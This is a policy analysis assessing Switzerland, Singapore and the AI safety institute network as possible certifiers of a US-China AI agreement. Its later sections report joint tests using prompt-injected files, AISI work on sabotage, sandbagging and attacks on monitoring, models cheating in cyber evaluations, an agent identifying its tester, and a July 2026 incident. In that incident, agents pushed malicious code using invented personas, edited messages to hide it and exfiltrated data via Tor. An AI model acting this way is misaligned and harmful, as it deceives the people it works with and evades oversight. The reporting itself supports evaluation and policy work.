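The commission held its first meeting five days after the armistice, partly because the Swiss had begun preparing the year before. They had struggled to find enough staff officers because leaving a civilian job for six months was a great personal hardship for qualified men. An AI certifier would have the same problem recruiting engineers.

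The inspections in North Korea were close to worthless. According to *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006), inspectors had to give two hours' notice, could check only shipments that the North had announced, and could not see original documents. At Manpo, a railway town on the Chinese border, they examined about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North's figures exactly.

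The commission's most serious test came in October 1953. The UN Command had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in crated jet fighters, and it asked for a mobile team to inspect an airfield at Uiju. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused and then delayed. When the team arrived, it found no crates. The Swiss member asked to see the airfield's flight records, to learn whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and the Swiss would not sign that, so the commission reported nothing.

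Conditions in the South were better at first, although the UN Command handled its reports carelessly. From April 1954 the Command imposed restrictions like those in the North. South Korea's government had never considered the commission neutral, and around New Year 1955 its police chief warned the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors that he could not guarantee their safety.

The UN Command accused those two delegations of vetoing inspections in the North and spying in the South. It also complained that the commission restricted its own actions while the North rearmed. The northern side mainly accused the UN Command, and it increasingly valued the commission, which gave it some influence in the South. Evidence of obstruction comes from the Czechoslovak side as well as from the Americans. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* cites internal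 Czechoslovak reports of false information from North Korea.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South. Its representative said the North had filed 162 reports on combat material, none mentioning aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969 in the same period. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records the legal argument that one party to a contract may stop performing its part while the other is in default. Jonsson considers the suspension itself a violation, because the armistice required both commanders to agree to any change. The last teams left the ports by 12 June. A year later the UN Command also dropped the limit on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea. The wish to modernise American forces probably mattered as much as the North's cheating.

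The Swiss had wanted to leave long before. They stayed because leaving would have pleased the Americans, and they wanted to show the communist countries that they did not serve American policy. Their delegation shrank from 96 men to 14, and a handful of Swiss officers remain on the border today. The commission never inspected anything again, but Zala and colleagues credit it with keeping a channel open between the two sides.

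The inspections would have failed even with better or more neutral Swiss officers, because the hosts controlled what the inspectors saw and a commission divided two against two could not agree on a finding. The head of the Swedish delegation also thought effective monitoring would need at least a hundred inspection sites on both sides instead of five. An AI agreement would fail in the same way if it let inspectors visit only listed data centres and read only summaries of the logs.

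If Switzerland were the only certifier, it would avoid tied votes. In Korea, the Swiss found that they constantly had to side with Sweden to balance the other two members, whatever they thought of the case. But a sole certifier would take all the blame for its findings.

### Crypto AG and Kaspersky

For decades, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company near Zug, partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought the company. They had its engineers weaken many of the machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. More than 100 countries bought Crypto's equipment, among them Iran, India and Pakistan. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in February 2020.

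China was not a Crypto AG customer, but the case still gives Beijing good reason to be suspicious. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had later used this knowledge to gather intelligence itself. Ministers apparently learned little about it. A Swiss government could therefore promise in good faith that its inspectors' equipment was clean and still be wrong. Chinese officials would be foolish to accept any sealed Swiss device that their own engineers had not taken apart.

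Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, tried to use Switzerland's reputation to win American trust. In 2017 the US government had ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, fearing Moscow could use it for spying. The company then moved its data processing for many foreign customers, including Americans, to Zurich, and opened a centre there where officials could examine its source code. It later offered to let an independent third party verify its products. The US Commerce Department still banned sales of the software to Americans in June 2024, because the company remained subject to Russian jurisdiction and the department thought no lesser safeguard would be enough.

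American officials banned Kaspersky's software because they were worried about who wrote it and which government could give those people orders. Moving servers to Zurich changed neither, so the ban was not a judgement on Switzerland. The officials would probably have the same worries about a Chinese model in a Swiss laboratory. But a laboratory needs less trust than Kaspersky did, because antivirus software runs on the customer's own computer and receives constant updates, while a laboratory can examine a model on machines cut off from the internet and then erase it.

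### What Switzerland could run today

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, are among Europe's best universities for computer science. With the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, they released an open language model called Apertus in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the limit in the test certificate. Swiss researchers therefore know how to train a large model, but they don't know how a frontier company runs one of its biggest projects or might disguise one.

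The centre's Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. A certifier would repeat only small samples of a training run. At 40% of full speed, Alps could repeat 1% of a run of 10^26 operations in just under three days.

The samples would also have to run on the same kind of chip as the original training run, since different chips round numbers differently and their results seldom match exactly. A laboratory that checked Chinese training runs might need Huawei chips, and the Commerce Department warned companies in May 2025 that using those could break American export rules. Switzerland's access to American chips is not guaranteed either. The Biden administration's short-lived controls of January 2025 left it off a list of 18 close allies with almost unlimited access, and a later administration could impose similar controls.

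Security is a bigger gap. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on 55 written submissions and a roundtable. Some respondents complained that Switzerland has no production-grade AI computing certified for private or regulated work. The sample is small and self-selected, but a country without certified computers for sensitive business data is not ready to guard a frontier model's weights. ICAIN, a computing network that Switzerland launched at Davos in January 2024, would not help much. It is meant to share computing power with researchers who lack it, including those in poorer countries, whereas a certifier's laboratory must limit access to very few people.

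The government's laboratory in Spiez, which works for the OPCW, is a better model. The OPCW collects the samples, adds control samples whose contents it knows, and sends them all under code to at least two laboratories. It then issues the finding in its own name. A Swiss AI laboratory could work the same way, with an international certifier choosing the samples and a second laboratory elsewhere repeating the work.

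Even under this arrangement, Spiez was drawn into a political dispute. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the laboratory had found a different poison, BZ, in samples from the Salisbury attack. The OPCW explained that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample it had included to test the laboratory. A laboratory doing similar work on AI should expect similar leaks, and the certifier must be free to publicly correct misleading claims based on them.

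Swiss law would be the easiest part. The Criminal Code forbids performing official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, so American or Chinese officials would need authorisation to gather evidence there. The Swiss government can give that authorisation, and a 2007 law also lets it grant immunities to international bodies. But it cannot make another country release a model, and American limits on foreign access or China's proposed export controls could keep the most important models in their home countries.

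Switzerland's most visible AI project is a summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the federal communications office. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN for ten years, to help shape the meeting. The summit's two priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, are broad enough to include certification but do not mention it. Participants in the April consultation wanted reusable tools instead of another declaration. One useful tool would be a trial in which American and Chinese experts test the same harmless open model in Geneva.

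The Swiss government expected to pay for its 2027 AI summit from existing funds, outside contributions and sponsorship (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It could not fund a standing inspectorate the same way, because a certifier could not take sponsorship from the companies it inspects.

### How Washington and Beijing treat Switzerland

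American officials have lately talked about Switzerland mainly as a trade problem. In August 2025 President Trump set a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, one of the highest rates in the world. He told the Davos forum in January 2026 that he had raised the rate after the Swiss president annoyed him on the phone. A joint declaration in November 2025 promised a ceiling of 15%, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs.

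New tariffs followed. Le News' *America imposes new 12.5% tariff on Swiss goods* (2026) reported that the US justified the July rate by claiming that Switzerland does too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. In late November the US trade representative proposed duties of up to 15%, alleging that Switzerland holds down its currency, gives drug companies generous tax breaks and lowers electricity costs for steelmakers, according to Le News' *America to raise tariffs on Swiss imports to 15%* (2026). The Swiss government rejected the charges and said that its central bank intervenes only to keep prices stable. The proposal does not single out Switzerland, since it also covers 13 other economies, including China, the EU and Singapore.

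None of these charges concerns neutrality, and the United States trusted Swiss diplomats to represent its interests in Tehran after it broke off relations with Iran in 1980. But the tariffs show how a president could punish a small exporting country for an unwelcome certificate, and Swiss officials would know this when writing one.

China is much warmer towards Switzerland. In August 2026 the two countries agreed to remove Chinese tariffs on 99.8% of Swiss exports after transition periods, as Swissinfo's *Deal reached to abolish nearly all tariffs on Swiss exports to China* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry said Switzerland was the first European country to upgrade its trade agreement with China in this way, according to Xinhua's *China willing to work with Switzerland to inject more certainty* (2026). Xi Jinping received the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, on 30 October and named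 AI as a field for cooperation. People's Daily Online's *Xi meets president of Swiss Confederation* (2026) reports that Xi praised Swiss support for free trade and multilateralism, but it does not mention neutrality. Beijing seems to value Switzerland as an open route into Europe. That makes Switzerland a welcome host for China, but American critics could cite this friendship to dismiss a certificate that favoured China.

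The two powers do not always need a neutral host. They negotiated a tariff truce in Geneva in May 2025, but they agreed on the new AI dialogue in Beijing and Washington, and *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* gives Shenzhen as the site of the dialogue's next exchange. Geneva would be most useful if relations got so bad that neither president wanted to visit the other.

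### A verdict on each role

| Criterion | Hosting talks | Hosting a laboratory | Issuing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Pass. Organising a meeting is enough | Partial pass. Good at repeating samples, with little experience of frontier models | Fail for now. Too few people could spot a falsified frontier training log |
| Perceived neutrality | Pass in both capitals | Possible, if both governments inspect the equipment | Doubtful. Sanctions or tariffs could follow an unwelcome finding |
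| Security against espionage | Pass, with ordinary precautions | Unproven. It needs a new, isolated site | Fail for now. Inspectors would carry both countries' secrets |
| Legal authority | Pass | Pass on Swiss soil, but each power decides which models to send | Fail without a treaty and new laws in both countries |

Switzerland could host talks immediately, and it could probably host a laboratory within a few years if it paid for a secure building and the two governments supplied and checked the computers themselves. Spiez shows that the Swiss can do this kind of work for an international body, even under pressure from a major power.

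Switzerland should not sign certificates in its own name. A treaty could fix the legal problem, although Swiss citizens can force a referendum on an important treaty by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days. With enough money, Switzerland could hire engineers. But it would still depend on trade with both countries it was judging, and its government would want to stay on good terms with them. Swiss engineers could do the same inspections while employed by an international certifier, whose head would sign the findings and take the blame.

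## Could Singapore do it?

Singapore has close relations with both powers and has already brought American and Chinese AI researchers together to write a joint document, though it lacks Switzerland's legal neutrality.

### Ties to both powers

Singapore has deep ties to both the United States and China, according to *Threading the Needle* (Liow, 2026), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center. It is not a formal American ally, but it gives US forces access to its air and naval bases, buys American weapons and exchanges intelligence with Washington. American investments in Singapore exceed $467 billion, more than those in China, Japan and South Korea combined. China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013.

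Singapore's leaders refuse to choose a side. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, said in 2024 that the country wanted to be "friends with all sides". Ministers take a position on each dispute separately, which sometimes annoys the United States or China. Singapore condemned the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 but backed the Iraq war in 2003. In 2016 it spoke up for international law after a tribunal rejected the basis of China's claims in the South China Sea. That November, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and kept them for two months. The official reason was a customs violation, but Liow notes that many people saw the seizure as a sign of Beijing's displeasure.

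Singapore also imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022 without a UN decision. If war broke out over Taiwan, Beijing would therefore worry about Singaporean inspectors for the same reason as Swiss ones, and also because American ships and aircraft might be using Singapore's bases.

### The safety institute and its tools

In 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a software toolkit that companies use to check their own AI systems against 11 principles, such as fairness and transparency. Project Moonshot, which followed in 2024, tests language models with standard sets of questions and helps testers try to provoke harmful answers. Both are open source, so American and Chinese engineers can read the code. Also in 2024, the government named a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, which belongs to the Network.

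These tools would help only with the "agreed safety tests" in the test certificate, not with counting chips or checking what they computed. AI Verify also leaves the testing to the owner, which a certifier could not allow.

Singapore has less experience than Switzerland in training large models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained an early 7-billion-parameter version of its SEA-LION model on about a trillion tokens. That took roughly 4 × 10^22 operations, less than a two-thousandth of the limit in the test certificate. Later versions adapt open models from Google and Alibaba to Southeast Asian languages, so the programme's engineers at least know US and Chinese open models well.

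Singapore's access to the most capable closed models is less certain. After Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the government would secure access to frontier AI. MDDI (2026), the digital ministry, replied in July that access was helpful for specific purposes such as advanced research. An agreement could oblige Washington to admit a certifier's staff, but they would need practice on such models before they could judge one.

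### What the Singapore Consensus covers

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They took part as individuals, so the document does not bind their employers.

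The Singapore Consensus sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also lists topics, including some verification methods, on which rivals could cooperate without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. A certifier would need the secure infrastructure that the paper lists as a priority, which would let outside auditors examine a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.

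The Consensus leaves out AI policy, so it does not discuss which systems governments should limit or who should inspect them. That omission probably made agreement easier, but it also makes the Consensus weak evidence that the two governments would accept an inspector, from Singapore or anywhere else.

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists the contributors. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came mainly from universities and research institutes. The new list adds staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and of a research academy under China's industry ministry. The American companies on it include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes are also listed, but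 CAISI, their American counterpart, is not.

The second document still excludes policy but comes closer to a certifier's work. It recommends research on hardware that would let companies "or even state actors" prove they are keeping commitments without revealing proprietary information. It also calls AI auditing immature, partly because some models can now tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that one version of Claude remarked so often on being tested that the tests could not give reliable evidence about its alignment.

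### The missing Nvidia servers

US suspicions of Singapore are mostly about chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable AI tool despite American limits on chip sales to China, and US lawmakers singled out Singapore as a possible route around those limits. A Singaporean minister replied that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to the country. Businesses in Singapore paid for many more products, but those were shipped elsewhere.

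Meanwhile, an anonymous tip-off had led Singapore to investigate servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were going to Malaysia, perhaps on their way to another country. Prosecutors charged three people in February 2025 and have since added charges and defendants. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the main allegation, which is that between November 2023 and February 2025, officers of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that the group would use the servers itself. Prosecutors are treating this as fraud against the suppliers, not as a breach of American export rules.

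On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, as many AI servers do, that would be about 7,300 chips. A secret data centre would need more than four times as many to finish a run of 10^26 operations within three months.

Singapore deserves some credit for its handling of the case. Its police acted on a tip that did not come from a foreign government, charged local businesspeople and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. But the alleged scheme ran for 15 months, even though Singapore has an efficient customs service and a strong interest in keeping its access to American technology. Investigators also had to seek information about Super Micro, an American company, to check the records, and a certifier tracking chips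 would need the same kind of help.

Relations with Washington have been uneasy since. In March 2026 American prosecutors brought a separate case over the diversion of AI technology to China. The following month, MHA's *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026), a home affairs ministry reply to parliament, said the US had not approached Singapore to share information about any Singaporean involvement. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Impact of and Enforcement Measures* (2026) records that in August a White House trade office included Singapore in a report on "shadow transshipment". American critics could cite that report whenever Singapore certified a Chinese data centre.

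### Meta, Manus and ten weeks of silence

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025. Five months later, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion. Chinese officials opened a review, arguing that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. They also barred its two co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). On 27 April 2026, China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw it, in a one-line statement (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

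Singapore's government said nothing publicly for ten weeks. In July a minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's action had not violated local laws and that Singapore respected both powers' national security considerations (Caixin Global, *Singapore Says China Didn't Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal*, 2026). Chee added that there had been no need to comment earlier.

Singapore's silence may have been sensible, since it was not a party to the deal. But a certifier has to tell both governments unwelcome things promptly. The case also shows that Beijing can still put pressure on a company based in Singapore if it can stop the founders at a Chinese airport. A certifier in Singapore would have the same weakness if it employed Chinese citizens or anyone with close family in China.

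### Pax Silica and WAICO

In December 2025 Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led statement on securing the supply chains behind AI. It was one of seven original signatories and the only one in Southeast Asia (Ang, 2025). MDDI (2025) called the declaration a non-binding commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Asia Society analysts note that the initiative also aims to "reduce coercive dependencies" and heavily implies that China is the coercive power.

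Membership has become a weaker sign of loyalty as the group has grown, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026 according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank. But China could still reasonably object to a certifier that had joined an American plan to depend less on China.

China has invited Singapore into its own organisation, WAICO. MDDI (2026) told parliament in September that the government was considering the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China. The ministry declined to compare WAICO with Pax Silica, saying that what mattered was the overall relationship with each partner. Neither power appears to have publicly demanded that Singapore choose between the two groups, but both exert more general pressure. Liow's study describes American officials using access to the US market as leverage over other countries' trade with China, and Xi has warned governments not to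 harm Chinese interests when they negotiate with Washington.

Joining WAICO might make Singapore look more balanced, or it might give the US and China each a membership to object to, but it would not improve anyone's ability to read training logs.

### Staff, pressure and spies

Singapore should be able to find a hundred inspectors. It aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners, and its government already ties the pay of ministers and top officials to private-sector earnings, so it would accept high salaries for engineers more readily than a UN agency would. But most of those practitioners apply AI and have never worked on a frontier training run. Many of the best engineers also work, or hope to work, for the companies that a certifier would inspect. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all expanded in Singapore, and more than 80 of the world's top 100 technology firms have a presence there.

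Singapore has sometimes stood up to a great power. In 1994 it caned an American teenager for vandalism after President Clinton had asked for clemency, although it reduced the sentence from six strokes to four. Its choice of 5G suppliers in 2020 is more relevant to AI. Singapore never formally banned Huawei, but the contracts for its main networks went to Ericsson and Nokia. The Belfer Center study attributes this to the risk that further American rules would cripple Huawei, and with it the whole network. American policy therefore affected the outcome without any American official having to threaten Singapore.

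A certifier would face that sort of pressure every quarter. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its annual output, so either power could do it serious damage without using force. The government could probably withstand one angry reaction to a finding, but it is less likely to keep issuing findings of "false" about the same country for years.

Keeping both intelligence services out would be harder still. In July 2025 Singapore disclosed that a hacking group called UNC3886 was attacking its critical infrastructure. Mandiant, an American security company, links the group to China, though Singapore has not named a state and Beijing denies involvement. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, later told parliament that previously unknown software flaws "cannot be completely eliminated", in an answer published by the opposition Workers' Party (2026). Human spies are a risk too. In 2020 a Singaporean,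 Dickson Yeo, pleaded guilty in Washington to working for Chinese intelligence. He had used a fake consulting firm to collect reports from Americans with access to sensitive information.

American intelligence might not need to break in to get a certifier's files, because Singapore could share them. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has publicly described intelligence sharing with the United States as part of the defence relationship. In 2013, Australian newspapers reported that Singapore's intelligence service had helped Australia and its partners tap undersea cables. Singapore could promise not to share the certifier's files, but Beijing would find it almost impossible to check that it kept the promise.

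### Host or certifier?

Singapore has experience as a host. Xi met Taiwan's president there in 2015, and Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018. Interpol, whose members include the United States and China, opened a cybercrime centre there in 2015. A laboratory would also be practical. Ten thousand advanced chips need roughly 15 megawatts, including cooling, and Singapore's data centres have more than 1,400 megawatts of capacity.

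| Criterion | Hosting talks or a laboratory | Certifying |
|---|---|---|
| Technical competence | Pass for talks. Partial pass for a laboratory, which could run agreed tests but would need outside experts on frontier models | Fail for now. Too few staff know a frontier training run from the inside |
| Perceived neutrality | Pass for talks. Possible for a laboratory, if both governments inspect the equipment | Doubtful. Beijing could cite the bases and Pax Silica, and Washington the servers and the trade with China |
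| Security against espionage | Pass for talks, with ordinary precautions. Unproven for a laboratory, which would need an isolated site and joint guards | Fail. The government exchanges intelligence with one of the two parties |
| Legal authority | Pass on its own soil, where the government can grant immunities to international organisations | Fail without a treaty and new laws in both countries |

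Singapore's government has proposed much the same role for itself. It organises the scientific exchanges, publishes its testing tools, and holds a Cyber Dialogue with the US and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. Teo sits on a UN-backed AI commission with American and Chinese members. No minister appears to have offered to inspect either country's data centres or to run a laboratory to check their models.

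The government could still do more without becoming a judge. At its next scientific exchange, it could give American and Chinese engineers the same prototype verification device and invite both teams to break it. Neither team would need access to a frontier model, and each could take its own findings home.

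## Could the network of AI safety institutes do it?

Singapore's institute belongs to the Network, a group of government bodies that already test AI models together. The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates its work, and China is not a member.

The United States launched the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a renewed focus on the science of measuring what models can do. Two leading members had already dropped "safety" from their names.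 Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June.

The narrower purpose would suit a certifier, whose job is also to establish facts, but the American member's description of its own role would not. That member, CAISI, is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the Network's discussions go on, and gives countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of taking part. Every government looks after its interests in an international body, but Chinese officials could quote this announcement in reply to any finding they disliked.

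### Three joint tests

The members have tested models together three times. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. Two larger exercises followed, and the reports on them list nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

The second exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe, compared how two models handled harmful requests in ten languages. Anyone can download the weights of both models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The exercise went as follows:

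1. The members took 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They translated these into nine other languages.
2. Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models.
3. Another AI model graded the answers, and people at the institutes graded them too.
4. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems.

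The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English level. They were weakest against jailbreaks.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. Of the two agents tested, the better one behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests, which the EU's AI Office helped run, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*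 (2025).

The members wanted to improve their methods more than to rank models, and a certifier would face the same problems they found. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If an agreement required a pass rate of 50%, a model like this one could meet or miss that threshold by chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks.

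The AI graders were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. When an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders marked it as a failure, but an AI grader sometimes passed it because the agent had not completed the crime. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. American and Chinese officials would have to settle many such cases before the tests began, or either side could dispute the grading afterwards.

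### The tests that the members have not agreed on

In February 2026 the members published a list of principles. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that testers should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They have not settled how much a tester should publish when the details could help an attacker, how far reports should follow a standard template, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

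A certifier would need answers to all of these. Its reports would have to look the same for both countries, and its test questions would have to stay secret. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for things like test questions about weapons or cyberattacks, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That rule is sensible for a research network, but a government couldn't check an unwelcome finding without seeing the questions behind it. The two governments could instead let a few cleared experts from each side read the questions after the test, and then retire those questions.

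The Network's first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), appeared in July. It covers only automated tests that already exist, such as sets of multiple-choice questions. It leaves out most of what a government worried about catastrophe would want to know:

- whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards
- what a model can do as an agent
- how likely a model is to misbehave when it has the choice
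- whether a model makes a person better at a dangerous task than an internet search would

The guidance also leaves out how to interpret the results. It builds on a draft from NIST, so an agreement that adopted it would start from an American text.

### What Britain's institute can test

AISI goes well beyond this guidance. American companies have voluntarily let it test models before release, and it can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This lets testers learn what a model could do for a thief who had stolen its weights, rather than mainly how good the filters are.

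AISI tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on simulated company networks. One network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI also checks whether models undermine the people working with them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods, which include testing whether a model would sabotage safety research. According to its list of publications, AISI has also attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally and compared ten ways to detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

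Few other bodies could run the "agreed safety tests" in the test certificate as well. But AISI has also found that reliable results are hard to get. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It also found that a model's measured ability rises when testers let it use more computing power, so an agreement would have to fix the amount of computing power as well as the questions.

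The test certificate also depends on how many chips a site has and what they computed. AISI's list, which runs to late October 2026, includes no data centre inspections or audits of a company's training logs, and the Network's joint tests involved neither.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had set several models a hacking challenge, with some filters off and the internet open so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations.

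In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, across 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible by permitted means, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

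AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no system to watch the agents as they worked, so its general security monitoring caught the traffic. A three-day delay could be disastrous for a certifier. If the model had been Chinese, AISI would have had to explain to Beijing why data had left a British government system by an untraceable route during a confidential test, and Beijing might not have believed it.

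An experiment in April points to another risk. AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one staff member, and a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can identify its tester may behave better than usual, and its owner could learn about the certifier from anything the model sends back.

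The institute responded well. It published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes, warned the people affected, and planned an outside review. It has since tightened internet access and is adding live monitoring. A certifier would need the same honesty and would also have to keep its test machines offline.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI has repeatedly tested Chinese models and compared them with American ones. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American models and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's narratives. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and CAISI later judged it to be the best Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones.

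CAISI (2026) published an assessment of the next major Kimi model's hacking ability on 23 July, this time jointly with Britain's AISI and a week after the model, Kimi K3, was released. In ten attempts at "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 finished once and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

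These findings are specific and useful. The browser test is public, so Chinese engineers could repeat it on Kimi K3, but they could not repeat the American half of the comparison because only trusted partners can use the American models with their safeguards off. A certifier would have to give both governments the same ability to check its work.

Some of the British findings are less flattering to the United States. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight Chinese models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute that wanted only to please Washington would have had little reason to publicise the narrowing gap.

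Beijing would probably give more weight to who did the testing. The Commerce Department oversees CAISI and also decides which chips China may buy. When several governments restricted DeepSeek's app in early 2025, China's foreign ministry accused them of politicising technology and stretching the idea of national security. It could easily make the same complaint about a certificate from CAISI, or from AISI, since the two worked together on Kimi K3.

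### Washington asks companies to bypass London

AISI's access to American models also depends on the White House. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy "because they're American companies".

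Anthropic had already withheld a new model, Mythos 5.1, from testing at AISI. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had then changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access. A Reuters account of that story, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about it.

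The American reason had some logic, since a government will want to fix any flaws a new model can find in its computers before anyone else has the model. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute reports nothing to Beijing. Washington would be much more cautious with a certifier that did. The White House also cut off and restored access by request, in less than three weeks, without a new law. A certifier in AISI's position could have lost access just as its quarterly certificate fell due, with no court or treaty to turn to.

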